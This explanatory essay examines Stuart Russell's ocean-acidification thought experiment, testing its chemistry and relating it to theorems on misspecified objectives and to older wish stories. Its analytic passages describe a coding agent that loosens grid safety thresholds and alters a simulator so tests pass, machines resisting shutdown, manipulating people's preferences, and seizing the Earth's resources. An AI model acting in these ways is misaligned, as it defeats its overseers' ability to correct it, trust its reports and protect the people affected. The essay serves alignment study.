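# Stuart Russell's ocean acidification example: a good goal that costs the world its oxygen

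## What Russell wrote, and whether the chemistry works

The ocean acidification example is a short thought experiment about artificial intelligence (AI) from *Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019), a book for general readers about keeping control of machines more capable than people. Russell imagines someone asking such a machine to reverse ocean acidification, the chemical change that carbon dioxide from human activity causes in seawater. The machine succeeds, but its method uses up so much of the air's oxygen that people suffocate. Russell uses the story to illustrate how competently pursuing a good goal can end in disaster when the people who set the goal leave something out.

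The story takes up one paragraph on page 138, in the fifth chapter, "Overly Intelligent AI". A machine is asked to counter the rapid acidification of the oceans. It develops a new catalyst, a substance that speeds up a chemical reaction and comes out of it unchanged. The catalyst causes an "incredibly rapid chemical reaction between ocean and atmosphere" that restores the sea's pH, the usual measure of acidity. The reaction also takes a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, "leaving us to asphyxiate slowly and painfully". The story ends with the word "Oops". Russell names no reaction, gives no time scale and does not explain where the figure of a quarter comes from.

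Stuart Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. UKRI's *Reith Lectures explore the impact of AI on our lives* (2021) notes that he founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI there. He and Peter Norvig wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a standard university textbook. Air Mail's magazine piece *The View from Here* dates his warnings about AI to the 1990s. Russell's own account in the book is a little more cautious. The textbook's first edition, in 1995, ended with a section on what would happen if the field succeeded, but the section reached no firm conclusions, and he had become convinced only by 2013 that the question belonged in the mainstream.

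### What the example is for

Russell uses the example to criticise what he calls the standard model, in which people build a machine that optimises, give it a fixed objective, and leave the rest to the machine. An objective is whatever people set a system to achieve, written as a goal or as a score to maximise. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, an essay in the journal *Daedalus*, gives two ordinary examples. A problem-solving program takes a goal and a cost function and finds the lowest-cost sequence of actions that reaches the goal. A reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error, takes a reward function and learns the behaviour that collects the most reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. Control engineers, statisticians and economists work in much the same way, minimising a cost or a loss or maximising a utility. Russell nevertheless calls the model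 a mistake, because outside the laboratory people have very little chance of writing down everything they want.

The objective in the ocean story concerns the pH of the sea. It is incomplete because it leaves out something the people who set it care about, in this case air they can breathe. The loss of oxygen is a side effect, a change that the objective neither requires nor penalizes. Russell calls the general problem the King Midas problem, a name he introduces on page 137, after the king whose touch turned even his food to gold. People have a King Midas problem when they get exactly what they asked for and find that it is not what they wanted.

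Before turning to the ocean, Russell discusses social media algorithms that maximise advertising revenue, and he expects readers to reply that this goal was ignoble from the start. So he supposes a noble one, curing cancer as fast as possible. Within weeks the machine has given every living person several kinds of tumour, since that is the quickest way to run the trials. He then offers the ocean example for readers who would rather solve an environmental problem. The cancer machine uses people as test material, so a rule against experimenting on people without their consent would have stopped it. The ocean plan differs because none of its steps concern people, who die only because the reaction consumes the oxygen they breathe.

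Russell told the story again in an interview for Radio Davos, the World Economic Forum's podcast, soon after giving the BBC's 2021 Reith Lectures. (He gave four of these annual broadcast talks and was the first computer scientist chosen to do so, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Stuart Russell*.) In the transcript, *The promises and perils of AI*, the host, Pomeroy, recalls that one of the lectures used the acidification case and asks what goes wrong in it. Russell repeats the figure of a quarter of the oxygen, but adds that death "apparently" takes "several hours", a figure missing from the book.

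He also extends the story. In the retelling, the people giving the order learn their lesson and tell the machine to spare the oxygen, but then the reaction might poison the fish. They rule that out, and then think to ask about the seaweed, "and on and on and on". This makes the example stronger than the original paragraph, because it answers the obvious reply that somebody should simply have mentioned oxygen. When Russell turns to his remedy, a machine that is unsure what people want and so asks before acting, he has it ask permission to get rid of "all the oxygen in the atmosphere", where the original had a quarter. He was speaking off the cuff, and it would be unfair to make much of the slip, though it does suggest that the exact figure never mattered much to him.

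### How much oxygen people can lose

The figure is wrong. How much oxygen the lungs take up depends on its partial pressure, the part of the air's pressure that oxygen supplies. Air at sea level has a pressure of about 101 kilopascals (kPa), and oxygen makes up 21 per cent of the air, so its partial pressure is about 21 kPa. Removing a quarter of the oxygen would leave about 16 kPa.

Many people already live at that pressure, because air thins with height. In the International Standard Atmosphere, the reference model that aviation uses, the pressure at a height of *h* metres is (1 − *h*/44,330)^5.26 times the pressure at sea level. It falls to three quarters of the sea-level value between 2,300 and 2,400 metres. Mexico City, home to some twenty million people, stands at about 2,240 metres. Airlines let cabin pressure fall to roughly the same level, so passengers on long flights spend several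 hours breathing air with about as little oxygen as the air that kills everyone in Russell's retelling.

If the world lost a quarter of its oxygen, most healthy people at sea level would live, but the world would still be in serious trouble. Many people with bad hearts or lungs would not cope, even on the coast. La Paz, at about 3,600 metres, would have the oxygen pressure now found near 5,800 metres, which is higher than any permanent town. Many ordinary fires would burn poorly or go out, because flames depend more on oxygen's share of the air than on its pressure, and that share would be below 17 per cent.

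The deaths Russell describes would require a much larger loss of oxygen. Losing half would make the air at sea level like the air at 5,500 metres, where climbers who have had time to adapt can manage for some weeks. That is higher than the highest permanent town, La Rinconada in Peru, at about 5,100 metres. Losing two thirds would come close to conditions near the top of Everest, where an unprepared person passes out within minutes. Slow asphyxiation over several hours probably requires a loss somewhere between the two. The book's figure is therefore too small by a factor of two or more, and changing "a quarter" to "more than half" would be enough to cause the deaths in the example.

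### What would take the acid out of the sea

The chemistry is harder to mend. The ocean takes up almost a third of the carbon dioxide that people emit, as Seabrook (2021), in *The ocean is our greatest climate regulator*, reports. The gas does not just sit there. It reacts with the water, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) explains, and the reaction makes the sea more acidic:

CO₂ + H₂O ⇌ H⁺ + HCO₃⁻

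The hydrogen ions (H⁺) on the right make the water more acidic. pH measures their concentration on a reversed logarithmic scale, so more ions mean a lower pH. Because the scale is logarithmic, the fall in surface seawater's pH from about 8.2 to about 8.1 means roughly 30 per cent more hydrogen ions. Scott (2021), in *COP26's ocean acidification failure*, contrasts that rise, which happened over the past 200 years, with more than 800,000 years of near stability. The sea is still alkaline, and "acidification" means that its pH is falling.

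Chemists can raise the pH again by removing carbon dioxide from the water or by adding a base, a substance that takes up hydrogen ions. Neither method requires oxygen. The carbon in carbon dioxide has already combined with all the oxygen it can hold, so it cannot burn. Plants and algae, which turn carbon dioxide into living matter, release oxygen in the process.

Russell's reaction also consumes about 600 molecules of oxygen for every molecule of carbon dioxide that acidified the sea. The atmosphere holds about 1.8 × 10²⁰ moles of gas (a mole is about 6 × 10²³ molecules), and 21 per cent of that, or 3.7 × 10¹⁹ moles, is oxygen. The reaction uses a quarter of this oxygen, about 9 × 10¹⁸ moles. The sea has absorbed about 180 billion tonnes of extra carbon since industrialisation, or 1.5 × 10¹⁶ moles.

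A defender of the story could point out that one type of reaction does use oxygen and raise pH. When oxygen takes electrons from a metal in water, each molecule of it yields four hydroxide ions, which are a strong base:

O₂ + 2H₂O + 4e⁻ → 4OH⁻

This is a fair point, and it is the most favourable chemistry available to Russell, but it does little to support his example. Cancelling the extra carbon dioxide takes about one unit of base per molecule, so the reaction would use some 4 × 10¹⁵ moles of oxygen. That is a ten-thousandth of the supply, too little for anyone to notice. The reaction would also need a vast source of electrons, such as metallic magnesium, which neither the sea nor the air contains.

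A catalyst also can't make up for the missing ingredient, because it changes how fast a reaction goes but not where it ends up. So the machine would have to find a reaction between air and seawater that is already favourable but hardly happens, and that would consume oxygen on a huge scale if sped up.

As it happens, there is one. Nitrogen, oxygen and water can combine into nitric acid:

2N₂ + 5O₂ + 2H₂O → 4H⁺ + 4NO₃⁻

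At ordinary temperatures the reaction is favourable until the acid reaches about 0.1 moles per litre, a pH of around 1. It happens very little because nitrogen molecules are very hard to break apart. In their 1923 textbook *Thermodynamics*, the chemists Gilbert Lewis and Merle Randall described the reaction and hoped that no catalyst for it would ever arise in nature. The reaction closely resembles Russell's scenario, since a catalyst would let it use up the oxygen, but it would make the ocean more acidic. Using up a quarter of the oxygen would make about 7 × 10¹⁸ moles of nitric acid. Spread through the whole ocean, that is more than twice what the sea's natural buffering can neutralise, and the pH would end up near 2.5, in the range of vinegar. Oxidising the organic matter dissolved in the sea would not help either, because it would use only about 0.2 per cent of the oxygen and would produce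 more carbon dioxide.

None of the methods people actually propose would use a noticeable amount of oxygen. The OA Alliance, a coalition that campaigns on ocean acidification, gives priority to switching to renewable energy, which deals with the cause. Other proposals would add base directly, for example as lime or crushed rock. OA-ICC's *Takeaways from COP27* (2023), a post from an international coordination centre on acidification, mentions "ocean antacid tablets", which Palau's ambassador to the United Nations had brought up at the 2022 climate conference. Adding base is hard because it takes so much material. Offsetting the carbon already absorbed would take something like 400 billion tonnes of quicklime, about a thousand years of the world's present production. Making that much from limestone would take around three years' worth of all the energy humanity uses, and would release a great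 deal of carbon dioxide.

### What is left of the story

The example fails as a literal forecast. The stated loss of oxygen would not kill most people, and the known reaction that could consume that much oxygen would wreck the sea the machine was asked to repair. Russell did write "a new catalyst", and a superintelligent machine might know chemistry that people do not. But the problem is the balance of atoms and energy, which even an undiscovered catalyst could not change.

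One way to defend the example is to suppose that the same catalyst also speeds up a separate reaction that uses up the oxygen. I find this defense more promising in outline than in detail.

The basalt under the sea floor contains a lot of iron that has not fully rusted. By a rough estimate, the top few tens of metres hold enough of it to absorb a quarter of the atmosphere's oxygen. The ocean's pH could then recover through one process while a separate process removed the oxygen. But solid rock reacts slowly, so it is hard to see how such a reaction could be "incredibly rapid".

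The details of the story can change, but it works as an illustration only if three conditions hold. First, the machine has to succeed. If it turned the sea to dilute nitric acid, that would be an ordinary failure, not a King Midas problem. Second, the harmful method has to be the best one by the measure the machine was given, for example by being faster or cheaper than spreading lime, because a machine that merely ignores oxygen has no particular reason to use it up. Third, the request has to leave out something people need to live, and the method has to use up enough of it to kill them.

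Speed matters too, perhaps more than Russell's paragraph suggests. His catalyst acts too fast for people to intervene. At the ordinary rate of gas exchange across the sea surface, a quarter of the atmosphere's oxygen would take about seventy years to enter the water, even if the water consumed every molecule on arrival. Only a reaction in the surface film could go much faster. Over seventy years people would measure the decline and have time to try to stop it, just as they would have time to object to a machine quarrying limestone by the hundred billion tonnes.

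## How an incomplete objective causes the harm

The ocean story illustrates an argument that does not depend on the chemistry, which is fortunate, since the chemistry fails. The argument has five premises:

1. The objective omits something that people value.
2. Some plan that damages the omitted thing scores higher than every harmless plan.
3. The system is able to find that plan.
4. The system is able to carry it out.
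5. Nothing stops it.

If all five premises hold, and the system takes the highest-scoring plan it can find, people lose whatever they left out of the objective. The machine can cause this harm without malice and without making a mistake by the measure it was given. The first premise is true of almost every request. A shopping list doesn't mention paying for the goods, for example, but this does no harm because the other four premises fail. A critic can reject the conclusion by denying any of the five premises. A common objection is that a machine clever enough to find the plan would also know that nobody wanted it.

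### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, people score the machine's plans by the share of the pH gap they close (the gap between the sea's present pH and its old one), minus 0.01 for every year the plan takes. Plan A spreads ground minerals in the sea for 40 years and closes the whole gap, so it scores 1 − 0.40 = 0.60. Plan B uses the catalyst and closes the whole gap in one year, so it scores 0.99 and the machine picks it. Plan B also uses up a quarter of the world's oxygen, but the score has no term for oxygen. A score that matched what people want would also subtract 10 times the share of oxygen lost. Plan B would then score 0.99 − 2.5 = −1.51, which is worse than the score of 0 for doing nothing.

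The machine uses the catalyst because a time penalty, however small, makes B score higher than A. Without the penalty, both would score 1. Russell's ocean request does not mention speed, so his example needs an unstated term of this kind. That assumption is plausible, since most people who want something done care how long it takes or what it costs.

A weaker planner that didn't find the catalyst would choose A, and people would consider it a success. Improving that planner until it finds B raises the machine's score by 0.39 and lowers the value to people by 2.11. The mathematician Norbert Wiener remarked in 1964 that the weakness of machines had protected people from errors like this.

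The obvious fix, forbidding any loss of oxygen, rules out plan B, but the machine may have a plan C that restores the pH in five years and kills everything living in the sea. If people would subtract 5 for a dead ocean, the plans compare as follows.

| Plan | Years | Harm | Machine's score | Worth to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: minerals | 40 | none | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B: catalyst | 1 | a quarter of the oxygen | 0.99 | −1.51 |
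| C: sterilised sea | 5 | all sea life | 0.95 | −4.05 |

With B forbidden, the machine picks C, which leaves people worse off than before the repair. People did not need to know exactly how much oxygen was worth to rank B below A. If the score had subtracted *w* times the share of oxygen lost, any *w* above 1.56 would have been enough, and people's true weight is 10. Rough weights would have worked if somebody had thought to include oxygen and then fish in the score.

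Russell makes the same point with a self-driving car. Someone tells it to reach the airport as fast as possible, so it drives at 180 miles an hour, and the passenger ends up in prison. If the passenger adds the speed limit to the instructions, the car accelerates and brakes as hard as it can, swerves through traffic to stay at the limit, and may push other cars aside at the terminal. The example is older than Russell's book. *Semantic Vector Spaces for Broadening Consideration of Consequences* (Summers Stay, 2018) quotes a 2015 version by the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, in which the car drives at 125 miles an hour.

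Adding rules can also have unintended effects. In Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), the roboticist Dorsa Sadigh describes often getting stuck in San Francisco behind a self-driving car that had stopped in the street. It had stopped for something like a plastic bag in the wind, because its programmers had told it to avoid contact with moving objects.

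Russell thinks patching a self-driving car's objective eventually works. With enough added considerations, the car drives much like a skilled driver in a bit of a hurry. This is possible because the damage is local and simulators and test drivers catch many of the faults. With a superintelligent system that acts on the whole world, he writes, "there are no simulators and no do-overs". That claim is too strong for the ocean case as he tells it, since chemists could test the catalyst in a sealed tank and watch the oxygen fall. It is harder to guard against a plan that people don't learn about until it is under way.

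### What kind of failure it is

The ocean machine achieves its goal of restoring the sea, so the lost oxygen is a side effect and not reward hacking. In reward hacking, a system scores well on the measure of a goal without achieving the goal. For example, a machine might recalibrate the pH sensors, or pour lime only around the buoys that carry them. Better sensors would prevent this, but even a sensor in every litre of water would not prevent the loss of oxygen under plan B.

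In 2016, Dario Amodei and colleagues listed the two separately among the ways AI systems cause accidents. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, takes up their list and treats every item as a form of misalignment. It compares the designer of an AI system to someone drafting a contract, who also has to put an intention into terms that cannot capture all of it.

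Writers use the term "reward hacking" loosely, however. Summers Stay applies it when a system satisfies its objective in a way that contradicts people's unspoken goals, which would include the ocean example. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses it even more broadly, for the undesirable outcomes of optimising a misspecified objective.

One of their own examples is reward hacking in the narrow sense. A coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid and is scored on the number of outages and on whether the code passes simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. This could cause a catastrophic blackout. Reward hacking can therefore do as much damage as a side effect, but the people in charge would need to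 look for it elsewhere.

It also matters whether a plan needs the harm to achieve its goal. The cancer machine's plan does, and so does the plan in Russell's milder example of a machine that persuades people to have fewer children in order to cut energy use. The ocean plan does not, because the pH would recover just as well if someone could replace the oxygen in the atmosphere as fast as the catalyst used it up.

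The machine gains nothing from the by-product, but that doesn't make the by-product easier to prevent, because the machine gains nothing from preventing it either. In the worked example, a plan D could run the catalyst for a year and then spend a second year putting the oxygen back. It would score 0.98, so the machine would still choose B, which scores 0.01 more but leaves people 2.49 worse off.

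A by-product can also lead to deliberate harm. Suppose people notice the oxygen falling and try to turn the machine off. Russell argues that a machine with almost any definite objective has a reason to prevent this. A machine told to fetch coffee, for example, can't do so once it is switched off. People who were irrelevant to the machine's plan would then be an obstacle to it. This argument is Russell's main support for the fifth premise, and it requires the machine to have abilities well beyond chemistry.

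### How often is "often"?

One example, with numbers chosen to make it work, cannot show that such plans are common. Russell had made a general claim in a 2014 comment on Jaron Lanier's essay *The Myth Of AI* (2014). He wrote that when a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable. Russell repeats the claim in the book, including the word "often", and adds that with practice a reader can see how "more or less any fixed objective" might end arbitrarily badly.

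The claim holds only if the variables are linked, so that giving up some of one yields more of another. It also depends on what the objective is. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a machine that makes widgets. If it has to make as many as possible, it gains by taking control of more and more of the world. If it has to make only 15, it seems to gain nothing by doing so, and the other variables can stay at ordinary values.

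Chance brings the motive back. Suppose the machine's score is −(*v* − 15)², where *v* is the number of widgets. Its expected score is then

−var(*v*) − (E[*v*] − 15)²

The second term depends on the average, and ordinary competent work brings it to zero. The first is the variance, the spread caused by accidents and interruptions. Even if the target is an ordinary number of widgets, the machine can always improve its score by reducing the variance further and so making that number more certain. To do this, it might build spare capacity, take over its suppliers, or remove people who could get in the way.

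Russell's request could mean restoring the sea's pH once or holding it at 8.2 indefinitely. A machine that can stop once the pH is restored has little to gain from controlling anything afterwards. If it has to keep the pH at 8.2, it has a reason to control whatever disturbs that level, and people's emissions disturb it most.

### Two theorems

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), written at the centre Russell founded in Berkeley, sets out conditions under which "often" becomes "always". In its model, the world has *L* attributes, and a person wants more of every one. The robot pursues a proxy objective that counts only *J* of them, where *J* is smaller than *L*. All the attributes draw on one limited resource, and each has a minimum value.

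They first prove that if the robot's optimisation converges, every attribute left out of its objective ends at its minimum. If one of these attributes were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the resources this frees to raise an attribute that the objective includes, and improve its score, so it would not have finished optimising.

The severity of the harm depends on the floor, which is the lowest value each attribute can take. The paper's example is a website that recommends content and has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total utility is the sum of the four, and their squares cannot add up to more than 100. Suppose the site starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7 (these starting values are invented), which gives a total of 16, and the proxy counts only the first two. As the algorithm shifts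 resources towards those two, the total rises to 20, with all four at 5, then falls to about 14.1 when the other two reach zero. With the floors at zero, the site therefore ends with a modest loss.

The main theorem is that, for any level of utility, however low, fully optimising the proxy will take the person below it if the floor of some uncounted attribute is low enough. Loosely put, this holds exactly when moving the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. (Mathematically, the set of feasible states with at least a given utility must be compact, that is, closed and bounded.) This condition would usually hold because of diminishing returns. Each further gain in revenue matters less to the person, while the diversity and well-being it displaces matter more.

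Oxygen meets the condition on floors, since people would die long before it ran out. The rest of the ocean example fits the theorem poorly, so the theorem supports Russell's argument better than it supports the example. The robot in the model can keep gaining by increasing what its objective measures, at least up to the physical limit, whereas Russell's machine has nothing more to gain once it has restored the pH. That is why it takes a quarter of the oxygen and not all of it. The theorem also assumes that lowering any attribute left out of the objective frees something useful, but giving up oxygen does almost nothing to restore the pH.

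Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give two ways to avoid this harm. In one, the robot holds every uncounted attribute constant, so any gain in its score is a real gain for the person. This is hard to do because there are many such attributes and nobody has listed them. A strict version would also forbid plan A, because quarrying minerals for 40 years changes a great deal.

Alternatively, the person can check the world at regular intervals and then revise the objective or switch the robot off. In the worst case this achieves nothing, because the robot could destroy a vast amount of something the objective omits for a tiny gain, and the only safe course is to switch it off at once. Checking helps if the objective always covers what the person currently cares about most, and if the robot wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with the time people take to react, and leaves them free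 to intervene. Russell's "incredibly rapid" catalyst does not meet the condition on speed.

The more recent result, from March 2026, concerns how much a designer would have to tell a machine to make it safe. Marklund and colleagues consider objectives that judge only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. They define catastrophe using two baselines. The first is the best expected result from a machine that acts with no information about the world or about what people want. An untrained robot, for example, falls over and lies there, useless and harmless. The second is the best expected result from a highly capable machine that knows the world but pursues an objective unrelated to anyone's wishes. They assume that the second result is much worse than the first, and they call performance catastrophic when it falls below a threshold set between the two. Catastrophe in this sense can include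 outcomes short of extinction that leave people worse off than the untrained robot would.

Under their assumptions, a safe objective has to carry at least this much information about what people want:

(1 / *p*) × *D*

Here *p* is the highest chance, averaged over the ways the world might be, that a capable machine could bring about any particular outcome. *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probabilities, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The designer writes the objective before anyone knows which outcomes the machine can reach, so the objective has to work like a long list of acceptable outcomes, which the machine goes down until it finds one it can achieve. If it can reach one outcome in a million, the list needs about a million entries.

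Nobody has measured the figures that determine whether that is too much to ask. If we invent a safety threshold of 0.5, a value of 0.01 for the pursuit of an unrelated objective, and a *p* of one in a million, the bound is about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes. Developers already use far more data than that to train a model. Marklund and colleagues expect much larger figures. Their rough guess for a coding agent is that a single outcome might take terabytes to describe, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

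The theorem also makes the severe assumption that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of any other. If that were true, someone who knows that people like air with 21 per cent oxygen would have learned nothing about whether they like air with 20.9 per cent. In practice, knowing that people need oxygen is enough to judge an enormous number of possible futures. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into groups and everything in a group has the same value. They argue that the bound can stay just as large, but this version still allows no learning from one group to another, and human preferences have much more structure than that.

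Their third theorem explains why limiting capability helps. It concerns a machine whose objective pulls it only slightly away from the uninformed machine's harmless behaviour. For any amount of information, however small, some objective and some degree of pull will do better than the harmless machine. Even a poor objective contains some truth about what people want, and a weak pull gains the benefit of it before the search reaches the strange plans. The planner that found only plan A did well for the same reason. The theorem proves that a good setting exists, but not how to find it or how much it would gain.

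### From the theorems to real systems

Neither result shows that any existing system will behave like the ocean machine. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the robot optimises its proxy fully, and real systems stop well short of that. Marklund and colleagues say that their results apply to any objective that today's industrial methods produce. But they note that developers usually stop training early and then release a model with fixed parameters, which is not explicitly optimising such an objective while people use it. They leave to future work whether the model may behave as if it were.

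Neither theorem gives a probability of disaster. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that research on badly specified objectives can establish particular ways of failing, but that every further step towards extinction needs its own evidence. Of the five premises, the theorems bear mainly on the second and assume the third and fourth.

In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) state the hypothesis that virtually any goal, pursued to the extreme, ends in human extinction. This is a much bolder claim than Russell's, and they take no position on whether it is true. Even if it were, it would apply only in the limit of extreme optimisation and would not indicate how near that limit is.

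Kovarik and colleagues ask what features a mathematical model would need to test the usual argument for the hypothesis. It would have to let the machine take apart almost anything in its surroundings, and include both outcomes that represent extinction and realistic ways for the machine to get around its restrictions. It also could not take human well-being as a given quantity, because part of the argument is that people cannot define such things precisely. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model does take it as given, and so does the worked example, which has a column for what each plan is worth to people. Kovarik and colleagues suspect that a model with all the necessary features would be too complicated to solve.

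## King Midas and other stories of the same kind

Stories about badly worded wishes are much older than theorems about them. Summers Stay lists Midas, genies, golems and bargains with the devil, and finds that in all of them the wish technically comes true, but in a way that defeats what the person really wanted. Russell's ocean example and several other stories about machines fit that pattern, though they differ in where the mistake lies.

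| Story | Request | What the request leaves out | How the harm comes about |
|---|---|---|---|
| King Midas | Everything he touches should turn to gold | Any exception, such as food | His food turns to gold |
| Sorcerer's apprentice | A broom should fetch water | An amount, and a way to stop | The water keeps coming |
| Monkey's paw | £200 | Where the money may come from | The son dies at work and his employer pays £200 |
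| Cancer cure | A cure, as fast as possible | The welfare of the test subjects | The machine gives everyone tumours |
| Climate system | Carbon dioxide at its preindustrial level | Human survival | The machine removes the people who emit it |
| Energy saver | Lower energy use | The wish for future generations | The machine persuades people to have fewer children |
| Paperclip maker | Paperclips | A limit, and everything else of value | The world becomes a factory |
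| Riemann machine | An answer to a problem in mathematics | A limit on resources | The machine seizes the Earth to build computers |
| Ocean | The sea's old pH | Breathable air | The reaction uses up oxygen |

### The old stories

In the version by the Roman poet Ovid, the god Bacchus owes King Midas a favour, and Midas asks that whatever he touches turn to gold. When his bread and wine turn too, he begs for release, and Bacchus sends him to wash the gift away in a river. Russell tells a harsher version, in which the king loses his family as well and dies of starvation. (The daughter who turns to gold seems to come from Nathaniel Hawthorne's retelling in the nineteenth century.)

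Midas's wish is too broad, and anyone who thought carefully about the words "everything I touch" would soon have realized that they included food. In Russell's example, rereading the request about the ocean's pH would not reveal the threat to oxygen, because that threat depends on a method the machine has not yet invented. Midas also asks for a power and then uses it himself, so his story has no search for the best plan.

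Goethe's poem *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* has no such search either. A boy casts a spell on a broom to make it do his job of fetching water. He doesn't say how much water he wants, and he has forgotten the word that stops the broom. He splits it with an axe, but both halves keep fetching. The order does leave out the amount, but if the boy had remembered the word, he would have stopped the broom when the tub was full, and the order would have seemed fine. The story is mainly about losing control of something after starting it.

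In W. W. Jacobs's horror story *The Monkey's Paw*, a talisman grants three wishes. A father wishes for £200. An official from the factory where his son works then reports that the son has died in an accident and that the company is offering £200 in sympathy. The parents wish him back, hear something knocking in the dark, and use the last wish to send it away.

Wiener, in *God and Golem, Inc* (1964), reads the moral as that magic is "singularly literal-minded". A person who asks for £200 without adding that the son must live gets the money whether or not the son survives. But Jacobs's paw seems worse than indifferent. Wiener's retelling mentions that a holy man gave it its power to prove the folly of defying fate, which would explain why it grants the wish so cruelly. A machine whose only goal was to produce £200 with little effort would have many easier ways than arranging a fatal accident.

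The old story closest to the ocean example is the less familiar Greek myth of Tithonus. The goddess of the dawn asks Zeus to make Tithonus, her lover, immortal but forgets to ask for lasting youth, so he withers for ever. Many people would want immortality, and Tithonus loses something the goddess never mentioned. The match is imperfect because he would have grown old without the wish, whereas people would have kept their oxygen if nobody had asked for the ocean to be repaired.

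### Wiener's warnings

Wiener (1960) applied these tales to machines in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in the journal *Science*. He worried chiefly about speed. Draughts programs could already beat the people who wrote them after 10 to 20 hours of practice. A machine might finish its task long before anyone understood what it was doing, and being able to switch it off would then help little, because people would not know that they should. Wiener illustrated this with the apprentice, who might have drowned before finding the spell if he had needed to look it up in his master's library.

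The article also gives the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. The owner is bankrupted by a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

According to Russell, Wiener had by 1960 identified the core issue as the impossibility of defining human purposes correctly and completely. Wiener's claim in the article is more guarded. He wrote that if people cannot effectively interfere with a machine once it is running, they need to make certain beforehand that its purpose is the one they "really desire". The factory owner could easily have described a sensible purpose, but he was ruined because he discovered the problem late.

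Wiener's best example of an omission concerns nuclear war. A machine would have to be trained on war games, because fighting enough real nuclear wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the nation. In 1964 Wiener added that the machine would pursue victory even if that meant the extermination of its own side, unless the definition of victory included survival. Survival is easy to leave out, like oxygen in the ocean story, because everyone takes both for granted.

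The 1964 book also explains why such mistakes are rarer in ordinary life. People usually pursue a wish in stages, compare each result with what they expected, and turn back if something looks wrong. The danger grows when a machine makes those comparisons and nobody can inspect the machine until it has finished. Failsafe devices help only against dangers that someone has already recognised, so the builders of a machine for treating seawater would have little reason to fit an oxygen alarm if they had not foreseen a loss of oxygen.

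Wiener then wrote, in a remark Russell quotes, that an inadequate view of human purpose had done relatively little damage in the past only because technical limits came with it. He called this one of many places where "human impotence" had shielded people from "human folly". Russell adds that this protection is quickly coming to an end.

### Russell's other machines

In Russell's cancer example, people ask a machine for a quick cure because someone dies of cancer every 3.5 seconds, or about 25,000 people a day. The machine reads all of the biomedical literature within hours and proposes millions of untested compounds. It then lacks patients to test them on, so it gives everyone tumours.

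The request leaves out the welfare of the people in the trials, and it has another fault that Russell does not mention. People want a cure so that fewer of them will suffer and die from cancer, but they asked only for the cure. If they had asked for fewer deaths from cancer, a plan to give the whole population tumours would have scored very badly. No such rewording helps with the ocean, because the loss of oxygen would be a disaster however healthy the sea became.

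In an October 2019 *New York Times* article, Russell (2019) used a different environmental example, in which a superintelligent climate control system has to return carbon dioxide to its preindustrial level and concludes that the human population should be zero. Mitchell, in *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, cited this example as showing a machine without common sense.

The climate plan also has a scientific gap. Removing people would end their emissions, but the carbon dioxide already in the air would take many centuries to fall back to the old level, so the machine would still need a way to take it out. If it had equipment powerful enough to do that, people would be a smaller problem, but part of the equipment would still be needed to offset their new emissions.

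In another of Russell's examples, a machine with the goal of reducing energy use persuades people to have fewer children until, eventually, there may be no one left. Russell distinguishes two ways of changing people's behaviour. One is to change their circumstances, for example by paying them or pointing a gun at them, which is expensive and difficult for a computer. The other is to change what they expect and want, which is much easier for a machine that spends hours a day with them and controls much of what they read and watch.

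The request does leave out the survival of humanity, but the manipulation is more troubling. Midas knows at his first meal that something has gone wrong, whereas people who have come to want small families may have no complaint. Telling the machine to respect their wishes would not obviously help, since it could change those wishes first.

### Paperclips and the Riemann hypothesis

The best-known modern story is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's, from 2003. In Quanta Magazine's summary, a superintelligent robot whose job is to make paperclips turns the whole world into a paperclip factory. Bostrom picked a trivial goal, while Russell picked noble ones to show that good intentions don't prevent harm. The cause of the damage also differs, because the ocean machine can stop once it has repaired the sea, while the robot, like the widget machine, has no upper target. It can always use more metal,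 land and energy, and people are both in its way and made of atoms it can use.

Russell and Norvig's textbook credits Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, with an example in which the machine has a goal it could finish. A program set to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, might take over all the Earth's resources to build more powerful computers. LessWrong's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* describes a more extreme version, in which the machine converts the whole solar system into computing hardware and kills everyone in the process. It attributes the idea only "possibly" to Minsky.

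In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with the company's model Claude. No machine took control of the Earth to produce the proof. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that the proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Independent mathematicians announced the next day that several checking programs had confirmed it.

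The proof rules out one reading of Minsky's story, that any machine able to settle the hypothesis would take over the planet first. Solving the problem took nothing like the planet's resources, so seizing them would have been a slow and roundabout way to find a proof.

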